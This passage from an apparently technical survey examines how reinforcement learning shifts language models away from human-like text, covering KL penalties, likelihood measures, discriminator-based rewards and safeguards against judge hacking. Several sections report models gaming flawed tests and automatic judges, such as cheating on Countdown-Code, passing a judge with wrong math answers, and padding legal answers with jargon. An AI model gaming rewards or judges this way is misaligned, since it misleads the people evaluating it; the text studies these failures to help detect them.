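The same three weights had more effect on stories. A larger weight kept the model's stories somewhat closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate, and even at a weight of 0.01 the model's stories were further from human ones than VARL's were. The penalty also pulled the model towards the SFT checkpoint, which was a poor target because its mix of story features was already further from the human mix than that of the model before SFT.

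All of the Countdown-Code demonstrations came from a language model, so that experiment tests closeness to demonstrations, not to people. VARL cheated 1% of the time, while a model that reproduced the demonstrations faithfully would cheat about 10% of the time. The lower rate is better behaviour, but it comes from a method that also rewards correct answers, so it doesn't measure resemblance.

### Why the penalty failed

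Damani and colleagues attribute the failure to KL constraining a model token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. A cheating output can share most of its tokens with an honest one and so have a low divergence. They give no measured KL values in their discussion to support this.

The divergence would be low whether it is calculated token by token or over whole outputs. The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs, and the divergence for whole outputs is the sum of the expected token terms. Suppose a single token determines whether the output cheats, and the starting model produces the cheating token 10% of the time. If the trained model always produces it and otherwise writes as before, that token contributes 2.3 nats and the others contribute nothing. Comparing the probabilities of whole outputs also gives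 2.3 nats.

The effect of a penalty weight depends on whether the training code sums the token terms or averages them. Over an output of 500 tokens, a total of 2.3 nats averages 0.0046 per token, and a weight of 0.01 on that average subtracts less than 0.00005 from the reward. Penalty weights from two studies are comparable only if both studies summed the terms or both averaged them.

A simpler explanation is that the penalties were too weak. If the starting model solves 20% of problems honestly, constant cheating raises its average reward by about 0.8. To cancel this gain at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, the penalty weight would have to be 0.8/2.3, or about 0.35, which is 35 times the largest weight in the experiment. The SFT model may have cheated less often than its demonstrations did, which would make the divergence larger. But even if it had cheated only once in a million attempts, the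 required weight would be 0.8/13.8, or about 0.058, almost six times the largest one tried.

The discriminator imposed a much larger penalty. If it gives a cheating output only a 2% chance of being a demonstration, the reward falls from 1 to 0.02. This 0.98 reduction is more than 40 times the 0.023 that the strongest KL penalty would subtract in the 10% case. Because the experiment compares a strong penalty with weak ones, it doesn't show that KL penalties in general can't prevent cheating.

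A stronger penalty might also have prevented honest learning. Raising the share of solved problems from 20% to 60% needs a divergence of at least 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or 0.38 nats. At a weight of 0.35, the penalty would be 0.13 for a gain of 0.4 in reward, so the model could still improve in principle. In practice, it also had to learn to search through more combinations, which would add to the penalty. Measuring the divergence in runs with weights between 0.01 and 1 would settle the question.

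Even a strong penalty would treat a cheating output and an honest solution alike if they were equally likely under the starting model, because it depends only on that likelihood. SFT on demonstrations that sometimes cheated had made cheating more likely under the starting model, which reduced the penalty for it.

### The likelihood of human responses

To measure whether a model has moved away from people, researchers can take text that people wrote and calculate how much probability the model gives to it. For a human response of *T* tokens, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) is:

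NLL = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token | everything before it)

Perplexity is e^NLL, and a lower value means the model predicts human replies better. If a model gives the three tokens of a human reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30. The average, which is the NLL, is 1.54 nats, so the perplexity is 4.6. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

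This measure is closely related to KL divergence. For whole responses, the expected negative log-likelihood is:

expected NLL of human responses = entropy of human responses + KL(people‖model)

The entropy reflects how varied people's responses are, and nobody knows its exact value. But it is the same for every model, so it cancels when researchers compare two checkpoints' scores on the same responses. If the total for a response rises by 0.5 nats on average during RL, the KL divergence between people's responses and the model's has also risen by 0.5 nats.

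The distribution of human text comes first in this formula, so a model scores badly if it gives little probability to anything that people often write. Lambert shows that SFT minimises KL in this direction, from the data to the model, which pushes the model to cover everything in the data. RL with a KL penalty minimises it in the other direction, from the model to a version of the starting model that favours high rewards, which lets the model concentrate on a few kinds of output. The likelihood of human text can therefore reveal omissions that barely change the KL divergence from the starting model.

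Perplexity per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Checkpoints from before and after RL normally divide text the same way, so their perplexities can be compared directly, but comparisons between models from different developers are often unreliable.

### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues used this measure to test whether models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Each entry is a plain-text transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw and how they responded.

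In one experiment, participants press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. One participant mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane". A model of human behaviour should allow for such mistakes. Suppose people press the correct key 90% of the time. A model that gives the correct key a probability of 90% has an average NLL of 0.33 nats. A model that gives it 99% predicts people less well, with an average of 0.47 nats, because its NLL is 4.6 nats on each human mistake.

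The researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The post-trained versions predicted human responses less well in almost every comparison. The average effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. The result held across prompt formats, and the gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

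Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual values. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so 0.11 and 0.14 are very small. If both models' losses were normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model would be higher than one from the base model 53% of the time for a *d* of 0.11, and 54% of the time for 0.14.

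The value of *d* can be small even when a change is consistent, because some human responses are much harder to predict than others, which makes the standard deviation large. If post-training raised the loss by 0.05 nats on every response and the standard deviation were 0.5, *d* would be only 0.1, although the model would give every human response about 5% less probability. Reporting the difference in nats as well is therefore useful.

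The gap between instruction-tuned and base models has grown across generations of Qwen. The average *d* was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Base models improved at predicting people over the same period, which may explain part of the widening. The effect sizes alone don't show whether the instruction-tuned models themselves got worse.

Post-training often makes a model's choices more predictable, which would raise its loss whenever people vary. Binz and colleagues found that post-training also changed which responses the models favoured, because the models' most likely responses matched human responses less often than before. If the models had only become more predictable, their most likely responses would have stayed the same and matched human responses at least as often.

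A researcher can run a similar check by adjusting the temperature. If RL changed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06, recalculating them at a temperature of 2 restores the original values. The researcher can choose the best temperature for each checkpoint on one set of human responses, then compare the losses on another set. Any remaining gap is due to something other than overconfidence.

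The study compares base models with finished ones, so the gap it measures reflects post-training as a whole, not RL alone. Reasoning models have the larger average gap, which fits the suggestion that training for correct answers overwrites human shortcuts. But developers often train reasoning models with SFT on other models' reasoning before RL begins, and that stage could have caused the gap instead. Scoring the same transcripts with Olmo 3's checkpoints from just before and after RL would separate RL's effect from that of earlier training.

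Prompting did little to make the models' predictions more human. Binz and colleagues added details about each participant to the prompts, such as age, nationality and education, and the effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02.

More training can help if it has a suitable objective. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of the Psych-201 experiments, predicted people better on experiments absent from its training, with an average *d* of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval is about 0.08 to 0.48, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The result shows that post-training need not make a model less human-like. It doesn't test whether RL could have the same benefit, because Centaur learned from examples of human behaviour.

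### Human replies in conversation

In an analysis published in September 2026, Kang and colleagues applied the same measure to whole messages instead of key presses. They gave models the start of a conversation and calculated the perplexity of the human user's actual next message. They also had each model write its own version of that message and calculated the perplexity of that version under the same model.

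The table gives their results for Reddit conversations.

| Model | Human messages, base → post-trained | Model's own messages, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 |

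The perplexity of human messages rose for all six pairs, both in this collection and in the other four, which covered conversations with chatbots, bookings and travel planning. The size of the increase varied widely. For bookings, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 5.1 for Mistral-Small-24B and from 5.0 to 72.2 for Qwen3-14B. The models' own messages, however, became more predictable to them in 29 of the 30 combinations of pair and collection.

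Modest changes in perplexity add up over a message. For Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit, post-training raises perplexity from 13.2 to 23.2, a difference of ln(23.2/13.2), or 0.56 nats per token. Over a 20-token reply, that is about 11 nats, so the post-trained model gives a typical human reply roughly 1/70,000 of the probability that the base model gave it.

Some of the increase may come from how the models were tested. Base models continued a plain transcript, while post-trained models received a chat instruction to write as the user. The Qwen3 models also normally reason before they reply. If the scoring placed the human message where the reasoning would usually begin, the first few tokens would get very low probabilities regardless of how well the model predicts people. Scoring both versions of each model in both formats would show how much of the increase comes from the format.

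Kang and colleagues argue that a model that matches people should find human messages and its own equally predictable, and they describe base models as close to this. Their figures support the weaker claim that base models come much closer to parity than most post-trained models but still tend to write messages that are less predictable than people's. On Reddit, the base models' own messages had perplexities 22% to 61% higher than the human ones. In one collection of chatbot conversations, the perplexity was 9.8 for the Qwen3-8B base model's own messages and 3.9 for the human ones.

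Equal perplexity on human answers and the model's own answers would not prove that the two have the same distribution. If people always answer "yes" to a question and a model answers "yes" half of the time and "no" the other half, the model's perplexity is 2 on both sets of answers.

Neither this analysis nor Psych-201 isolates the effect of RL. The 2017 work on negotiation agents does, on a small scale, and the agents' perplexity on human messages rose by only 0.07 nats per token during RL. For newer models, Kang and colleagues cite Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), who found that training a dialogue model for a judge's approval lowered the likelihood it assigned to the real human responses.

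### Where likelihood falls short

To measure likelihood, researchers need the probabilities a model assigns to text they supply. Anyone can calculate these for an open model, but developers of proprietary models often don't provide them and seldom release the checkpoint from before RL. Outsiders therefore have to study proprietary models through their outputs.

Memorized text can also distort the comparison. If the test conversations were in the base model's pretraining data, the model may assign them high probability because it memorized them. Later training could weaken that memorization, and the resulting drop in probability would look like a general drift away from human-like text. Testing on human text written after the model's training data cutoff avoids this problem.

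An excellent score doesn't guarantee human-like output. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do half of the time and produces gibberish the other half. A reader would notice the problem at once, but the model still gives every human response at least half of its true probability, so the NLL of a whole response rises by no more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Over a reply of 20 tokens, that would raise the perplexity from 13.2 to at most 13.7, and over a story of 500 tokens, the change would be almost undetectable.

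When a researcher scores a human text, the model predicts each token from words a person wrote, but when the model writes, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, including its mistakes. SFT trains a model to give human stories a high likelihood, yet Damani and colleagues found that their SFT model's own stories lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops, which they attribute to small errors that build up as the model writes. Scoring human text cannot reveal these errors, so researchers need to pair likelihood with measures of the model's own output.

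## Reading the measures together and guarding against gaming

Every measure described so far misses some kinds of change, so a study of RL's effects needs several, and their results may conflict. The story-writing experiment by Damani and colleagues is a useful example because it reports a win rate, a measure of variety and a distance from human text for the same models. One of its training methods rewards the model for fooling a classifier, so the experiment also shows what can happen when a measure becomes part of the reward.

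### How VARL rewards resemblance

VARL trains two models side by side. A generator writes outputs, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote a given output. The generator's reward is:

reward = *C* × *D*

*C* is 1 if the output passes the task's check and 0 if it fails, and *D* is the discriminator's estimate. As the generator learns, the discriminator keeps training on human outputs and on the generator's outputs that pass the check.

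The optimal discriminator follows from its training objective. Suppose one kind of output makes up a share *h* of the human outputs and a share *m* of the generator's passing outputs, and the discriminator sees equal numbers from each source. For that kind of output, training maximises:

*h* × ln *D* + *m* × ln(1 − *D*)

The slope of this expression is *h*/*D* − *m*/(1 − *D*), which is zero when *D* = *h*/(*h* + *m*). The best estimate is therefore the human share divided by the sum of the two shares.

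In the earlier table of tones, 10% of people's stories and 55% of the model's were ominous, while each of the other three tones made up 30% of people's stories and 15% of the model's. If passing stories had the same shares, the reward would be 0.10/0.65, or 0.15, for a passing ominous story and 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, for a passing story in any other tone. Training would push the model away from ominous stories. If the model overshot and wrote only hopeful ones, the updated discriminator would lower their reward to 0.30/1.30, or 0.23. The reward for any kind of story falls as the model overuses it, which discourages diversity collapse.

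Averaged over all of the generator's outputs, the expected reward is:

pass rate × (½ − ¼Δ), where Δ = Σ (*h* − *m*)² / (*h* + *m*)

Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It divides the squared gap between the human and model shares of each kind of output by the sum of the two shares, then adds up the results. The total is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. In the example, Δ is 0.46, so the average passing story gets 0.385, compared with 0.5 for a perfect match.

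The other reward formulas that Damani and colleagues considered have drawbacks. For instance, if the reward for passing outputs were ln(*D*/(1 − *D*)), an ominous story that passed would get ln(0.10/0.55), or −1.7, which is less than the 0 for a story that failed. Using *D* itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a passing output never gets less than a failing one.

However, the product is not always higher for the more human-like model. A model that passed half of the time and matched people exactly would have an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, while one that always passed, with the distorted mix of tones above, would get 0.385. This matters for stories because a story passes if a judge prefers it to a human one, so a perfect imitator of people would pass only about half of the time.

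### One experiment, three measures

Damani and colleagues took prompts and human stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit collection, and kept the stories that readers scored highly. They used 25,000 examples for training and 200 for testing. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on the human stories, then started three more runs from that checkpoint: RLVR, VARL and a run with only the discriminator's reward. They then checked whether Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite preferred the model's story to the human story for the same prompt.

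For testing, the researchers used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with a different prompt. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories for 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and type of ending, with 4 to 12 possible labels for each feature. The researchers used the share of stories given each label to calculate each feature's entropy and its total variation distance from the human stories, then averaged each measure over the 15 features.

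VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR won slightly more often, but its stories had the lowest entropy and were the furthest from the human mix. Besides the excess of ominous stories described earlier, about 30% of RLVR's stories were labelled overwritten, compared with almost none of the other methods' stories. SFT lowered the win rate and moved the stories further from the human mix. The discriminator-only run stayed close to the human mix but hardly improved the win rate.

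Win rates alone would have made RLVR look like the best method, but its lead over VARL could be due to chance, because a win rate near 22% on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Entropy alone would have shown that RLVR's stories were less varied, but not which kinds of story had become too common. By distance alone, the discriminator-only model would have looked like a success, even though the judge rarely preferred its stories. Together, the three measures suggest that RLVR produced a narrow style that wins comparisons, and that VARL's stories won almost as often without that style.

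VARL's 22% is still far below the 50% expected if its stories matched human writing. They were compared with popular stories, which made the test harder than a comparison with typical Reddit stories, but the model had also trained on stories of this kind.

The win rate also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the model's complete stories and human ones, however well the 15 features match. The model's stories have a win rate of 22%, while other human stories from the same source would have one of 50%. Changing a given share of the stories can't move the win rate by more than that share, so at least 28% of the model's stories would have to change to reach 50%. The distance is therefore at least 0.28 at this judge's estimated win rate, or 0.22 at the upper end of the confidence interval.

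The example stories in the paper have faults that don't show up in the averages. In the SFT model's story, the hero takes a deep breath five times and his heart swells with joy three times. In VARL's story, a farmer's son works for months to reach his missing brother, but the reunion takes half a sentence, and the next paragraph begins in the middle of a trade deal at an elven shipyard. One story isn't enough to tell how common a fault is, but evaluators can use it to find faults worth counting across many stories.

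### How far to trust the evaluation

A language model wrote the list of 15 features, and the researchers did not adjust it. This kept them from choosing features that favoured their method, but left the choice of what to measure to a model. Some labels also overlap. "Dark", "tense" and "ominous" are separate tones, so GPT-5.5 might label a menacing human story "dark" and a similar model story "ominous". Merging the three labels and recalculating the distance would show how much the overlap affects it.

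GPT-5.5 was both the test judge and the labeller, so a single blind spot could affect both the win rate and the distance. A second model could check the labels, but two models can agree and both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, two model labellers agreed on 93.6% of runs. When people reviewed some of the runs, each labeller matched the human label in only 19 of 25 usable cases (76%). That review was a targeted audit of disagreements, so it doesn't estimate overall accuracy, but it shows why people should label some of the stories too.

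With 200 stories from each source, the noise floor is about 0.12 for a feature with ten equally common labels. Averaged over the 15 features, it would be about 0.09 if all labels were equally common, and lower otherwise. The gap of more than 40 percentage points in ominous stories is much too large to be noise. Small differences between two methods' average distances could be noise, so the study should report an interval for each average.

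The entropy calculation pools stories written for different prompts, so it measures only across-input diversity. Measuring per-input diversity as well would require several stories for each prompt.

### Choosing what the discriminator sees

Damani and colleagues initially gave the discriminator complete stories. It relied heavily on length, an easy clue that had little to do with the writing. As the generator trained, its stories swung between longer and shorter. Training was also less stable, and the generator won fewer comparisons with human stories.

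They had better results when they gave the discriminator only summaries. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite described each story in up to three sentences under each of five headings: plot and structure, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. The summaries removed most differences in length and formatting, so the discriminator had to use properties closer to the ones the researchers cared about.

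The summary prompt therefore determines which differences are measured, and two sets of stories can have identical summaries even if their prose differs greatly. For example, a generator could give every heroine the same name, or end every paragraph with a one-line sentence, and the summaries might never mention it.

The choice also affects the evaluation, because the summary prompt asks about tone, descriptive detail, coherence and originality, which are all among the 15 features used to measure distance. VARL was trained to match people on these properties and RLVR was not, so VARL's smaller distance partly reflects how well it learned its own reward. A more independent test would calculate the distance using only features the summary prompt doesn't ask about, such as verb tense, first- or third-person narration and the amount of dialogue. If VARL were closer to people on these too, the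 resemblance would extend beyond the properties it was trained to match.

The discriminator's accuracy during training is also a poor measure of resemblance. Damani and colleagues updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch was below 80%, to stop it from overpowering the generator. A classifier trained without this limit might distinguish human text from generated text more accurately, so an evaluation needs a new classifier, trained without the limit after the generator's training has finished.

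### What happens to a measure under training

The discriminator's changing reward is a response to a general problem with fixed rewards. Any automatic judge makes some mistakes, and RL makes the outputs that benefit from them more common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known study of this problem, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the amount of optimisation. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

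Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems, whose answers anyone can check. He trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to satisfy a judge that was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers to 200 held-out problems changed over 150 training steps with three of the judges.

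| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

With the weakest of these judges, the model ended with a perfect score from the judge and almost no correct answers. To check whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers. The small model's accuracy ended at 32%, so the judge's reward had caused the collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 5 percentage points with the reward for correct answers but made no detectable gain with any judge.

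Some of the answers that fooled the strongest judge looked convincing. In one solution, every step was set out correctly, but the sum of 5, 8 and 28 was given as 31 instead of 41. The judges had accepted some wrong answers before training, and RL made such answers more common. More discerning judges were generally fooled less, but the experiment covers only small models and one kind of problem.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar pattern in legal reasoning. After RL, the model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples was 43 percentage points lower, while its answers had more citations and legal phrasing and were 86 words longer on average. Early in the run, accuracy on a smaller held-out set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, although the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. A researcher relying on KL as a warning sign would probably have missed the problem.

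A model can satisfy a judge in this way even without RL. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the added text was meaningless.

### A comparison from music

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator in a similar way for music in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, presented at ICLR 2026. They trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. Ordinary RL rewarded chords that fitted the melody, and the model learned to repeat a few safe ones. They then added a reward for chord sequences that the discriminator classified as human-composed.

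They measured harmony as the share of time in which the melody's note belonged to the current chord, and diversity with the Vendi Score.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| RL without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| RL with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Human-composed data | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator recovered most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. As with VARL's stories, one measure came close to the human value while another stayed well below it. The supervised model was more varied than the human data but fitted the melody worst.

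Wu and colleagues calculated the diversity score with an embedding model taken from one of their reward models, so the score is not fully independent of training. An outside embedding model would be a useful check. They also had 12 experienced musicians play with three anonymous systems. The musicians gave the new system the highest average ratings, and its lead over an earlier RL system was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. But the earlier system had also trained on less data and without a bonus for varied choices, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

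This method adds the discriminator's reward to the other rewards, whereas VARL multiplies them. The difference matters when cheating is easy. Suppose one program passes a flawed test by cheating and has a *D* of 0.02, while an honest program fails with a *D* of 0.5. Addition gives the cheating program 1.02 and the honest one 0.5, but multiplication gives them 0.02 and 0. Damani and colleagues found that multiplication worked much better than addition on the cheating task, but that the choice made little difference in bug fixing, where the human-like edits were usually also the small ones. In the music study, doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456, so addition also requires a suitable weight.

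Adversarial training of this kind can be hard to get right. Wu, Li and Yu (2021), in *TextGAIL*, note that earlier text generators trained against a discriminator often did worse than ordinary supervised training once researchers tuned the sampling temperature. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, write that as the model approaches the experts it imitates, a classifier that scores one answer at a time falls to chance accuracy, and its rewards become noise. They made training more stable by having the classifier compare an expert's answer with the model's, with a tie as a possible result.

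### Checks that training has not touched

The simplest safeguard is to test with a judge that had no part in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge used only at test time. The study also takes the outputs that the training reward scored above the SFT model's and counts how many the judge flags as reward hacking. If the count is high, much of the apparent improvement is false.

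A different judge may still share the first one's weaknesses. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore uses two test judges from different model families. Even that may not be enough, since *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against a reasoning judge learned to produce outputs that also deceived other model judges on a popular benchmark.

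Judges can also disagree about whether model or human writing is better. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), one of four judges rated a model's stories above human ones, while the others favoured the human stories. A study using only that judge would have reported the opposite result.

Using several judges in the reward may make it harder to exploit. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, found that simply averaging judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring outputs on which the judges disagreed worked better than any single judge. But a judge used in the reward can't also provide an independent test, so at least one has to stay out of training.

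A measure can influence a model even if it is not part of the reward. Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints that all have a true win rate of 22%, tests each on 200 prompts and reports the best result. If the errors were independent, that result would be about 27% on average, through luck alone. The researcher should therefore use one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint and another to measure the win rate they report.

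The final test also needs human text that the discriminator hasn't seen and that nobody has used to adjust a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes tuning a judge's prompt on a small set of code repositories until the judge agreed with human labels in 80% of cases. On the full set, agreement was 51.9%.

Finally, people should read model and human texts without knowing which are which, and should see several from each source together so that they can spot repetition. Asking readers to describe what seems odd before showing them a list of features can reveal problems that the list missed. If 5% of a model's outputs have a fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Researchers can then count the fault in a larger sample and in human text, since people may make the same mistake just as often.

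### Common patterns and what to check next

The table applies when each change is larger than chance would explain and is measured against the checkpoint just before RL. More than one explanation can be true at once.

| Pattern after RL | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate up, diversity down, distance from human text up | The model overuses a few traits that the judge likes | Find the traits that grew most, then compare outputs with and without them using a new judge |
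| Win rate up, diversity unchanged, distance up | The model has exchanged one varied mix for another, or writes well in ways that people seldom do | Compare the shares of each category and have people read the outputs blind |
| Win rate unchanged, distance down | The model matches the measured features but not the quality of human writing | Look for repetition and incoherence, and measure features left out of training |
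| Training judge's win rate up, new judge's unchanged or down | The model exploits the training judge's mistakes, or the two judges have different tastes | Ask people to judge the outputs on which the two judges disagree |
| Win rate close to 50%, but a classifier easily separates the texts | The judge is guessing or ignores the difference, good and bad outputs cancel out, or the classifier uses a trivial clue | Check the share of ties and the spread of individual win rates, then remove clues such as formatting and retrain the classifier |
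| Variety of wording up, variety of meaning down | The model expresses similar ideas in different words, or repeats itself less within each output | Measure repetition within single outputs, then read several outputs to the same prompt |
| Pass rate up, edits larger | The model rewrites whole programs, or now solves bugs that need larger fixes | Compare edit sizes on bugs that both checkpoints fixed |
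| Small KL divergence, large distance from human text | The starting model was already far from people, or RL made an occasional habit universal | Measure the starting model's distance and count the habit before and after RL |
| Human text more likely under the model, but the model's own outputs worse | Small errors build up as the model writes, or faulty outputs sit alongside good ones | Read complete outputs and measure how faults increase with length |
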